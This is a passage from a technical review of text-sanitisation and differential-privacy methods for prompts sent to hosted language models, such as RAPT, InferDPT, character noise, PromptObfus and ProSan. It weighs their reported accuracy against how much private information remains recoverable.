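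Li and colleagues believe that the extra task teaches the model better representations of the text. A simpler possibility is that the extra layer learns the 40 plain tokens by position and ignores the noisy ones. The plain tokens are the same in every example, so the correct answer for the first position is always "erect", whatever the sanitiser turned it into. If the layer does this, the model isn't learning to undo the noise, and the extra loss might simply help a badly adjusted training run get started.

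Several follow-up tests fit this explanation. In the later version, five random sequences gave accuracies between 84.2% and 84.8%, so the choice of words hardly matters. Drawing from several sequences during training, which would make learning by position harder, helped only slightly. A longer sequence and a larger extra layer each helped more. The benefit shrank when the extra layer was limited to a small vocabulary.

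To support their view, the researchers compared the model's internal representations at ε = 100. After training with plain tokens, the representations of film reviews were closer to those of a model trained on clean text, especially in the deeper layers. But the researchers reduced each representation to two dimensions before measuring the distance. In the first version, the model with plain tokens also scored only 50.8% at this setting, so any improvement in the representations did not help with the task.

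### Separating the two remedies

The later version adds the part-of-speech rule, so it changes only nouns, verbs, pronouns and prepositions. With BERT and prompt tuning at ε = 175, accuracy on the film reviews rose from 68.8% to 72.9% with the rule, and to 73.1% when the plain tokens were added too. The plain tokens therefore added 0.2 points, compared with 25 in the first version. That would be about two sentences if the test set had 872, as Qu and colleagues' did.

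The comparison isn't exact, because the later version adds plain tokens only to text that already follows the rule. But accuracy after training without any remedy also rose between the versions, from 50.2% to 68.8%, which left much less room for the plain tokens to improve it.

The rule's own gain is also weak evidence about tasks in which the sensitive words are the useful ones. At the same ε, the rule changes fewer words and spares adjectives, which often carry the opinion in a film review. Keeping words such as "dull" and "brilliant" should make it easier to classify reviews as positive or negative.

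Li and colleagues report that the rule consistently improves accuracy, but their results on the film reviews for T5 with prompt tuning show the opposite. The values of ε are much smaller for T5 than for BERT because the two models' embeddings have different scales.

| Version and method | ε = 1 | ε = 2 | ε = 3 | ε = 5 | ε = 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First, no remedy | 49.3% | 55.6% | 67.4% | 74.9% | 85.6% |
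| First, plain tokens | 52.0% | 70.9% | 76.1% | 86.7% | 89.1% |
| Later, no remedy | 49.3% | 55.6% | 67.4% | 74.9% | 85.6% |
| Later, part-of-speech rule | 55.1% | 55.9% | 64.3% | 63.0% | 76.5% |
| Later, rule and plain tokens | 56.3% | 57.4% | 65.1% | 65.9% | 77.4% |

The rule appears to lower accuracy by 3 to 12 points from ε = 3 upwards. On the question pairs, it appears to lower accuracy by 8 to 15 points from ε = 2 upwards. On the customer reviews, it raised accuracy at every setting.

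The likely explanation is that the two versions' results aren't comparable. The rows without a remedy are identical to the last decimal, which would be very unlikely if the researchers had rerun the experiment. They seem to have copied the old row and set it beside new runs with different settings. The prefix-tuning row supports this because it did change. Without a remedy at ε = 7, T5 scored 90.9% in the first version and 74.7% in the later one. The scale of the noise may also have changed, because the first version reports that 12% of words are replaced at ε = 0.45 when using T5's embeddings, and the later version reports the same rate at ε = 5.

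So the T5 figures don't show that the rule is harmful, but they don't support the claim of consistent improvement. Where the later version compares new runs with each other, the rule helps. For T5 with prefix-tuning, it raised accuracy on the film reviews by 7 to 18 points, and the plain tokens then added a further 0.1 to 1.7 points.

### Llama and Mistral

In the later version, Li and colleagues also tested two much larger models, Llama 3 (8 billion parameters) and Mistral (7 billion). They adapted these with QLoRA, a form of LoRA that saves memory by compressing the frozen model, and sanitised the film reviews using BERT's embeddings.

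| Model and method | ε = 25 | ε = 75 | ε = 125 | ε = 150 | ε = 175 | Original text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, no remedy | 69.8% | 75.6% | 78.6% | 85.5% | 89.6% | 96.6% |
| Llama 3, rule | 76.8% | 79.4% | 83.6% | 87.2% | 93.6% | 96.4% |
| Llama 3, rule and plain tokens | 77.6% | 80.3% | 85.2% | 88.4% | 93.7% | 96.5% |
| Mistral, no remedy | 65.3% | 72.6% | 75.1% | 83.4% | 87.2% | 94.1% |
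| Mistral, rule | 68.9% | 73.5% | 75.4% | 85.6% | 90.2% | 94.3% |
| Mistral, rule and plain tokens | 70.1% | 75.1% | 76.2% | 86.4% | 91.5% | 94.2% |

At ε = 175, both models lost about 7 points without a remedy, compared with almost 20 for BERT with a tuned prompt. These experiments changed both the model size and the tuning method, so we can't tell how much of the improvement comes from the larger model and how much from QLoRA. In the first version, plain tokens also significantly improved prompt-based tuning on a T5 model with 3 billion parameters. LoRA looks like the safer option for a customer who can choose.

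Most of the rule's gain here is roughly what changing fewer words would produce. Nouns, verbs, pronouns and prepositions make up perhaps 60% of English text. MADLIB replaces about 14% of words at ε = 150, so the rule would reduce this to about 8%. A straight line between Llama 3's results without the rule at ε = 150 and 175 gives an accuracy of about 88% when 8% of words change, and the rule scored 87.2%. The same estimate for Mistral is 86%, against 85.6% with the rule. At ε = 175, the rule did slightly better than such an estimate for both models. A user who wants fewer changed words could get a similar result by raising ε, though the provider would then see more of the original nouns and fewer of the original adjectives.

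The results under heavy noise are surprisingly good. Qu and colleagues' fully trained BERT did no better than chance at ε = 50, but Llama 3 was right 69.8% of the time at ε = 25, where the noise is twice as large, without any remedy. The bigger model may detect traces of the original in the substitutes, or the program may have added less noise than the stated ε requires. Another group should repeat this experiment before anyone relies on it, because a model that can still detect sentiment in such text may also be able to detect private information.

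### Writing text instead of choosing a label

Li and colleagues also tested a writing task, WebNLG, in which the model turns short structured facts into sentences. They scored T5's sentences with BLEU, which measures how much their wording overlaps with human-written ones on a scale from 0 to 100. Some of the test facts came from topics the model had seen in training, and others from new topics. They ran the sanitiser at ε = 1, which is heavy noise for T5.

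| Text and remedy | Prefix-tuning, seen topics | Prefix-tuning, new topics | Prompt tuning, seen topics | Prompt tuning, new topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original text | 60.1 | 45.4 | 51.9 | 36.9 |
| Sanitised, no remedy | 19.0 | 15.1 | 16.4 | 12.7 |
| Rule | 39.5 | 24.5 | 34.7 | 18.7 |
| Rule and plain tokens | 45.5 | 27.5 | 40.7 | 22.9 |

The plain tokens added 3 to 6 points here, more than in the later classification tests. Even with both remedies, the model's score was only about three quarters of the original on seen topics and three fifths on new ones.

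Training a model to write raises a privacy problem that classification doesn't have, because the model learns from example answers that restate the facts in the input. The provider can read the private facts in these answers if the user sends them as they are, so sanitising the input achieves nothing. If the user sanitises the answers too, the model learns to write sentences with wrong words in them. The medical practice would face the same choice if it wanted a model trained on its own summaries.

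Overlap scores can also miss the most serious mistakes. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Prompt Perturbations Break Generation?*, note that after a small change to the prompt, a model's answer can stay similar overall but get one important name, relationship or conclusion wrong. They split the answers to the original and altered prompts into segments, match the segments by meaning, and train LoRA adapters to reduce the largest differences. This made summaries more robust to typos, deletions, synonyms and paraphrases. MADLIB's substitutes are usually much further from the original than a synonym is, so a summary based on them could easily name the wrong drug and still score well.

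### What the simulated attacks covered

Li and colleagues tested privacy by attacking BERT's representations of sanitised customer reviews. One attacker had full access to the model's weights. Others trained a small network to turn the representations back into words, looked for names, or guessed a private attribute of the writer, such as gender. Replacing nouns and verbs protected the reviews better than replacing conjunctions and determiners such as "the". On the film reviews, with ε from 25 to 175, RAPT was more accurate than plain MADLIB at the same level of protection against the attacks on words and names.

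This is a fairer comparison than one at the same ε, because it accounts for the rule changing fewer words. But the accuracy figures again come from film reviews, where unchanged adjectives are especially useful.

In the attribute test, the first version compared RAPT at ε = 100 with full training on noisy embeddings and with two methods that add noise to a model's outputs. All four scored between 60.1 and 60.6 for protection, so the test barely distinguished them. Their accuracies ranged from 75.5% to 79.1%, and full training had the highest. The later version reports that RAPT beats all three at equal protection, and that its lead grows as protection gets stronger.

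None of these attacks combines the sanitised word with its context and the known behaviour of the sanitiser, as Tong and colleagues' attacks did, and none uses a large language model to restore the text. The researchers also acknowledge in the first version that they did not test whether an attacker could tell that a given text was in the training set. RAPT's text comes from MADLIB, so attacks that work on MADLIB should also work on RAPT.

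A bigger problem is that the noise levels at which prompt tuning works give little privacy. At ε = 175, about 95% of words reach the provider unchanged, so almost every name and illness in a message would be readable. Even at this setting, BERT with both remedies lost 15 points of accuracy on the film reviews.

### Choices that make little difference

Accuracy depends little on which model's embeddings the sanitiser uses. Li and colleagues sanitised film reviews with embeddings from five models, setting ε separately for each, at values from 5 to 150, so that 12% to 16% of words changed. BERT with prefix-tuning then scored between 83.1% and 87.3%, with the highest score on text sanitised using T5's embeddings. The score was 83.6% with embeddings from BioBERT, a version of BERT trained on biomedical text, but a test on film reviews doesn't measure whether those embeddings give better substitutes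 for medical words.

Lengthening the prompt from 10 prefix vectors to 100 raised accuracy by 2 to 3 points and increased the number of trained parameters from 0.61 million to 1.51 million. This gain is far smaller than the gap between prefix-tuning and full training in the first version, which suggests that a provider can't close the gap just by adding vectors.

### Tuning without sending words

Some newer systems avoid training on replaced words, which removes the main difficulty in RAPT. In *Efficient and Privacy-Preserving Soft Prompt Transfer for LLMs* (2025), the user tunes the prompt vectors on their own small model and then transfers them to the provider's large model, so the training text never leaves the user. Tuned vectors can still reveal private training data, so the user adds noise during training with a form of DP-SGD. This resembles DP-OPT, except that the user sends vectors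 instead of a written instruction. New messages still need separate protection.

*Towards Privacy-Preserving Large Language Model* protects new messages as well, by having the user's device send noisy vectors. An encoder on the device pools the text's embeddings, so the provider doesn't receive one vector per word. The provider first trains its language model to take these pooled vectors as input, then trains it further on the customer's private examples with noise added. The reported accuracy is close to that of the same system without noise. This fits the pattern in RAPT's results, because here the provider trains the language model itself on the noisy input.

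## Accuracy when a sanitised prompt goes to an unchanged model

Most people who use a hosted model can't train it, so their sanitised text goes to the same model that serves everyone else. That model wasn't trained on the odd words the sanitiser substitutes, so it has to infer from context what the text probably meant.

Strong models can sometimes give a useful answer to a sanitised prompt. In an example from *InferDPT*, GPT-4 continued the sentence "Sam lives in downtown Boston" by writing about walking through historic streets. Light sanitising changed the sentence to "Ben lives at urban Boston", and GPT-4 wrote about historic landmarks, which would still suit Sam. Heavier sanitising replaced Boston as well, giving "Lin living at city Barcelona", and GPT-4 wrote about cafes and beaches, which would not suit Sam.

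The model works only from the sanitised text, so the provider can learn anything the model can infer from it. Suppose a patient mentions one of three lung complaints, and the sanitised message leaves all three equally likely. The model can always name the general subject correctly, but it will name the right complaint only one time in three. If it named the right complaint nine times in ten, the provider could do the same by reading the answer. When a correct answer must contain a private detail, the provider can therefore recover that detail at least as often as the model answers correctly.

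### Summaries and translations of news articles

Carpentier and colleagues sanitised 1,500 news articles using MADLIB with Asghar and colleagues' extra ranking step. They asked two larger models, Llama 3 (8 billion parameters) and Gemini 2.0 Flash, to summarise each article or translate it into French. They also tested small models, with 60 million to 1 billion parameters, that a user could run locally. They scored each result by its similarity in meaning to the original article, with a maximum score of 1.

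| Model | Summary of the original article | ε at which summaries of sanitised articles reached 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| T5 (60 million parameters) | 0.78 | 1,750 |
| BART (400 million) | 0.79 | 1,150 |
| Llama 3.2 (1 billion) | 0.80 | 1,450 |
| Llama 3 (8 billion) | 0.86 | 650 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.83 | 650 |

These values of ε apply to Llama 3's embeddings. Up to ε = 250, every model scored between 0.04 and 0.12, so the summaries had almost nothing to do with the articles. Above that, the larger models improved much faster than the small ones, which shows that they are much better at reading damaged text.

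At ε = 650, the larger models' summaries of sanitised articles were still worse than T5's summaries of the originals. Llama 3 averaged 0.82 at ε = 1,000, barely more than the best small model scored with the original text. For a summary, the medical practice would usually do as well or better by running a small model on its own computer than by sending sanitised text to a larger one.

The noise levels that gave good summaries also left a lot of private information readable. The researchers show an invented personal record sanitised with BART's embeddings at ε = 100, a little above the level at which the larger models' summaries stopped improving. "Emily" became "Rachel", but the street address stayed the same, the date of birth moved by one day and only one digit of the social security number changed. Many of the other changes affected only spaces or capital letters, such as "andHer" for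 "and her", which count as changed tokens but don't hide the original text from a reader.

Like overlap scores, the similarity score would probably barely register a wrong date of birth in a summary.

### Predicting whether a prompt is worth sending

Because the same ε damages some articles much more than others, Carpentier and colleagues propose a program on the user's side that checks each sanitised prompt before sending it:

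1. A small local model does the task twice, once with the original text and once with the sanitised text.
2. The program measures how similar the original text is to the sanitised text and to each of the two results.
3. From these three similarities and ε, a regression model predicts how good the hosted model's result will be.
4. If the prediction is good enough, the program sends the sanitised prompt. Otherwise, the user gets the small model's result from the original text.

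The researchers counted a prompt as wasted if the predicted score was more than 0.1 too high. When the prediction used only ε, this happened for 13% to 25% of prompts, depending on the task, the models and the embeddings. With Llama 3.2 as the local model, it happened for 5% to 15%.

The highest reported saving, 20% of prompts, comes from translation by Gemini, where the share of wasted prompts fell from 25% to 5%. However, the local model had also corrected the sanitised text before Gemini received it, so the 25% and 5% describe different prompts. Without the correction, the share fell to 13%, a saving of 12% of prompts. Even this may be too high, because the count includes prompts with such low predicted scores that the program wouldn't have sent them anyway.

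The check also weakens the privacy guarantee, because the decision to send depends on the original text. A provider that receives a prompt knows that it passed the check. If the prompt is a single word and the check is strict, the word is probably unchanged. The researchers argue that this reveals little about a long text, which seems reasonable if the program sanitises each text only once. A program that kept trying until one version passed would tend to send versions close to the original.

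### Repairing the answer on the user's computer

*InferDPT* sanitises the text on the user's device and sends it to the hosted model with an instruction to continue it. A small model on the device then receives the hosted model's continuation and the original text, which still contains the private details, and writes a new continuation that fits the original.

One original text described a man who had waited 19 years for a visa. GPT-4, which received only the sanitised version, wrote about a woman hoping for a new life in the United States. The local model, Vicuna (7 billion parameters), reused the hopes and the long uncertainty but attributed them to the man. Because the local model also receives the original text, the final answer can be correct about details that the provider can't recover.

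The researchers gave the system the first 50 tokens of each text and asked for 100 more. The table shows MAUVE scores, which measure how closely the results resembled human writing (higher is better). The sanitisers ran at ε = 3.

| Method | News | Wikipedia | Scientific papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with the original text | 0.671 | 0.453 | 0.736 |
| Vicuna with the original text | 0.197 | 0.158 | 0.366 |
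| GPT-4 and Vicuna, SanText+ | 0.407 | 0.255 | 0.230 |
| GPT-4 and Vicuna, CusText+ | 0.581 | 0.321 | 0.455 |
| GPT-4 and Vicuna, RANTEXT | 0.587 | 0.274 | 0.395 |

GPT-4's help improved the results a lot on news. On scientific papers, it added little with RANTEXT and made the results worse with SanText+, perhaps because papers depend more on precise terms. The researchers describe the overall quality as comparable to GPT-4's, but on this measure that is roughly true only for news.

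On another measure, coherence, the system scored higher than GPT-4 did with the original news articles (0.736 to 0.632 using RANTEXT). Carpentier and colleagues call such results incoherent, since a damaged prompt shouldn't improve the answer. The measure is probably at fault, because it compares the meaning of the continuation with that of the opening, so a continuation scores higher when it stays close to what the text has already covered.

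RANTEXT is the researchers' own sanitiser. It adds noise to a token's embedding, then lists every token that is closer to the original embedding than the noisy point is. It draws the replacement from this list, favouring the closest tokens. It deletes tokens outside a vocabulary of 11,000, which removes many unusual names. The privacy proof covers only the final draw, although the list also depends on the private token.

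The local model takes up 3.89 GB. On the researchers' professional graphics cards, it took about 3.6 seconds to write 100 tokens, on top of the 2.8 seconds GPT-4 had already taken. An ordinary office computer would be slower. Newer small models should repair answers better than Vicuna, which dates from 2023, but they also give users less reason to use a hosted model at all.

Local repair suits writing tasks, in which the hosted model supplies ideas and phrasing. It would help less if the practice asked whether two drugs are safe together. If the sanitiser had changed one of the drugs, the hosted model's answer would be about a different pair of drugs, and the local model would have to produce the right answer itself.

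### Changing letters instead of words

*Protecting User Prompts Via Character-Level Differential Privacy* relies on the hosted model's ability to guess common words. The user's device randomises every character separately, choosing from 94 letters, digits and symbols. It keeps a character with probability

$$\frac{e^{\varepsilon}}{e^{\varepsilon}+93}$$

and otherwise replaces it with one of the other 93 at random. The hosted model then repairs the text before doing the task.

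A model can easily read "Pje2$e c4pq a d&ctBr" as "Please call a doctor", because grammar, context and the surviving letters leave few alternatives. But if a patient's name is changed from Chervy to "Ch%r$y", the original could just as well be Cherry or Charly.

The researchers tested this on 1,304 medical records and 10,000 Enron emails. The table shows how many words GPT-4o mini restored exactly in the medical records. The second column, calculated from the formula, gives the chance that the noise leaves a six-character word unchanged.

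| ε | Six-character word untouched | Personal details restored | Other words restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5 | 1.4% | 0.6% | 17.9% |
| 5 | 5.4% | 6.0% | 42.9% |
| 5.5 | 14.5% | 17.9% | 70.0% |
| 6 | 28.8% | 33.9% | 83.1% |
| 7 | 61.4% | 74.1% | 92.5% |

At most of these settings, the model restored personal details only slightly more often than the noise left a six-character word untouched, so it was mostly copying names that had survived. It did reconstruct the other words. At ε = 5.5, summaries of the restored records were about 80% similar to summaries of the originals. Full names were harder to restore than single names, and streets were harder than cities. Even a recovery rate of 17.9% would expose about four personal details per record, because each record contained about 22.

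The researchers compared character noise with MADLIB and with Presidio's redaction. When character noise and MADLIB hid a similar share of personal details, character noise generally gave better summaries on both datasets, because a wrong letter is easier to correct than a wrong word. Presidio also allowed good summaries, because it changes only the details it redacts. But it has no adjustable noise level, and it can miss a record number or contact detail in an unusual format.

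Character noise relies on sensitive words being rare, but in medical text they are often common. Names, places, phone numbers and record numbers counted as sensitive in the test, but illnesses did not. A model would probably restore "depression" as easily as "doctor". A provider with a list of the practice's patients could also match "Ch%r$y" to the right person.

The formal guarantee is weak too, because ε adds up over the characters of a word. For a six-character word at ε = 5.5, the total is 33, which means one word can be about 200 trillion times as likely as another to produce a given output. The practical protection depends on how well the hosted model repairs text. The researchers recommend ε = 5.5 for GPT-4o mini and ε = 6 for the weaker Llama 3.1 8B, so a stronger model would require a lower value.

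### PromptObfus

Li, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Anti-adversarial Learning*, give up the formal guarantee and choose replacements that should not affect the answer. Their system, PromptObfus, uses two models on the user's computer:

1. Software masks names, places and organisations, along with some of the rarest other words. A setting k controls how many rare words it masks.
2. A small language model suggests words for each gap.
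3. The program discards suggestions that are too close in meaning to the original word.
4. A second local model stands in for the hosted one. The program calculates how sensitive that model's loss is to the prompt with each suggestion in place, and keeps the suggestion with the lowest sensitivity.

In one example, the question was about unstable emotions described by a "39-year-old driver in Toronto". Sanitisation changed the phrase identifying the driver to "a commercial driver of two" at the lightest setting and "one professional assistant in general" at the heaviest, but the emotions stayed in the text.

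The table shows how well GPT-4o mini sorted news articles by topic and how well two attacks worked. The success rate of the nearest-embedding attack roughly measures the share of words that stayed the same.

| Method | Topic accuracy | Words recovered by the nearest-embedding attack | Names and places recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original text | 87.5% | – | – |
| Presidio | 83.3% | 71.5% | 0% |
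| SanText+ | 55.3% | 49.1% | 34.3% |
| PromptObfus, k = 0.1 | 85.3% | 61.9% | 0% |
| PromptObfus, k = 0.3 | 83.8% | 49.7% | 0% |

PromptObfus at k = 0.3 and SanText+ seem to have changed a similar share of the words, but their accuracies differed by 28 points, so the choice of substitutes clearly matters. Every accuracy figure is a multiple of 0.25%, which suggests a test of only 400 articles, so the smaller differences mean little.

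SanText+ did better against masked-word prediction, which recovered 11% of its words, compared with 23% to 25% for PromptObfus. The zeros in the last column are also less impressive than they look, because the attack targeted named people and places, which PromptObfus's first step removes.

A test with 400 invented counselling dialogues is more informative because the attacker had to infer each person's occupation. The attacker succeeded 60% of the time with the original text, 46% at k = 0.1 and 17% at k = 0.3. Accuracy at answering questions about the dialogues fell from 96.9% with the original text to 96.0% at k = 0.1 and 90.5% at k = 0.3.

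PromptObfus has no formal guarantee limiting what an attacker who knows the method can work out. It always picks the suggestion with the best score, so a provider could run the same models and check which original words lead to the substitute it received. Li, Yin and colleagues did not test this attack.

The system took 2.6 seconds to process 100 tokens on a high-end gaming graphics card. For sorting articles, its stand-in model had also been trained on labelled examples of the same task. A user with such a model could probably use it to sort the original articles and wouldn't need a hosted model.

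### Sending pooled vectors instead of text

The system in *Towards Privacy-Preserving Large Language Model* sends noisy vectors instead of words, and each vector is an average over four tokens. Its encoder is small enough to run without a graphics card, but the user can't send the vectors to an ordinary chat service, because the provider's model needs special training to process them.

After that training, Llama 3.1 8B averaged 73% accuracy on medical and legal questions, compared with 93% for the same system without noise. This 20-point loss is large, although the paper calls it minimal. The model scored 35% when it had been trained to read the vectors but had no further training on medical and legal examples.

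An attack that used a version of GPT-2, a model from 2019, to reconstruct the medical prompts recovered fewer than 1% of patients' ages and about 10% of their symptoms. A current model might recover more. Averaging the vectors in groups of 16 made reconstruction harder but lowered accuracy on the legal questions from 90% to 76%.

Word replacement with MADLIB scored only 27.5% in the same medical and legal tests. That comparison is unfair because dividing a fixed total ε among the tokens made MADLIB's replacements nearly random.

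Users also can no longer read what they are sending and check it for private details. The provider still sees the model's answer in plain words, and a diagnosis in the answer may reveal the patient's problem even if the prompt is unreadable.

### Topics and opinions against facts, numbers and code

In *The Fire Thief Is Also the Keeper*, Shen, Xi and colleagues (2024) tested SanText+ at ε = 15 on tasks that need more exact answers: medical exam questions, summaries of chat conversations and requests for code. The table compares their results for GPT-3.5 with tests of GPT-4o mini on easier tasks.

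| Task and measure | Sanitiser | Tested by | Original text | Sanitised text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive or negative film review (accuracy) | PromptObfus | Li, Yin and colleagues | 87.2% | 86.7% |
| News topic (accuracy) | PromptObfus, k = 0.3 | Li, Yin and colleagues | 87.5% | 83.8% |
| News topic (accuracy) | SanText+ | Li, Yin and colleagues | 87.5% | 55.3% |
| Medical exam questions (accuracy) | SanText+ | Shen and colleagues | 52.1% | 20.5% |
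| Summaries (overlap with a human summary) | SanText+ | Shen and colleagues | 0.307 | 0.126 |
| Code (similarity to correct code) | SanText+ | Shen and colleagues | 0.312 | 0.162 |

Sentiment and topic classification tolerate changed words because many words in a text point to the same answer. But the SanText+ results on news topics show that accuracy can fall sharply even on these tasks when the substitutes are poor and the model has not been trained on text containing them.

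Shen and colleagues' example question from the medical exam has five possible answers, so an accuracy of 20.5% is about what guessing would achieve. Changing one symptom or drug name can make such a question unanswerable, and the sanitiser could also change drug names in the answer options. Despite this loss of accuracy, SanText+ hid only about half of the patients' names in this test.

The researchers' own system, ProSan, uses a local model to find the words that matter least to the answer and replaces only those. GPT-3.5 then scored 49.8% on the exam questions, and ProSan hid 96% of the private details across the three tasks. However, the researchers had inserted those details themselves and made sure they were irrelevant to the answers. Carpentier and colleagues object that ProSan doesn't deal with words that are both sensitive and important. In one example, ProSan changed the patient's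 name but left "Marfan Syndrome", because the question was about how to treat it. It also changed the patient's age from 30 to 70, which could affect the choice of treatment in a real case.

Numbers are difficult because a nearby value is still wrong, as the errors in Prϵϵmpt's financial calculations showed.

Changing names in code easily breaks it. If a variable called "total" appears five times in a program, a sanitiser that draws a fresh substitute each time may give it five different names, and the program will no longer run. Using one substitute throughout would avoid this error, but the model would still need the original names of any library functions the program calls.
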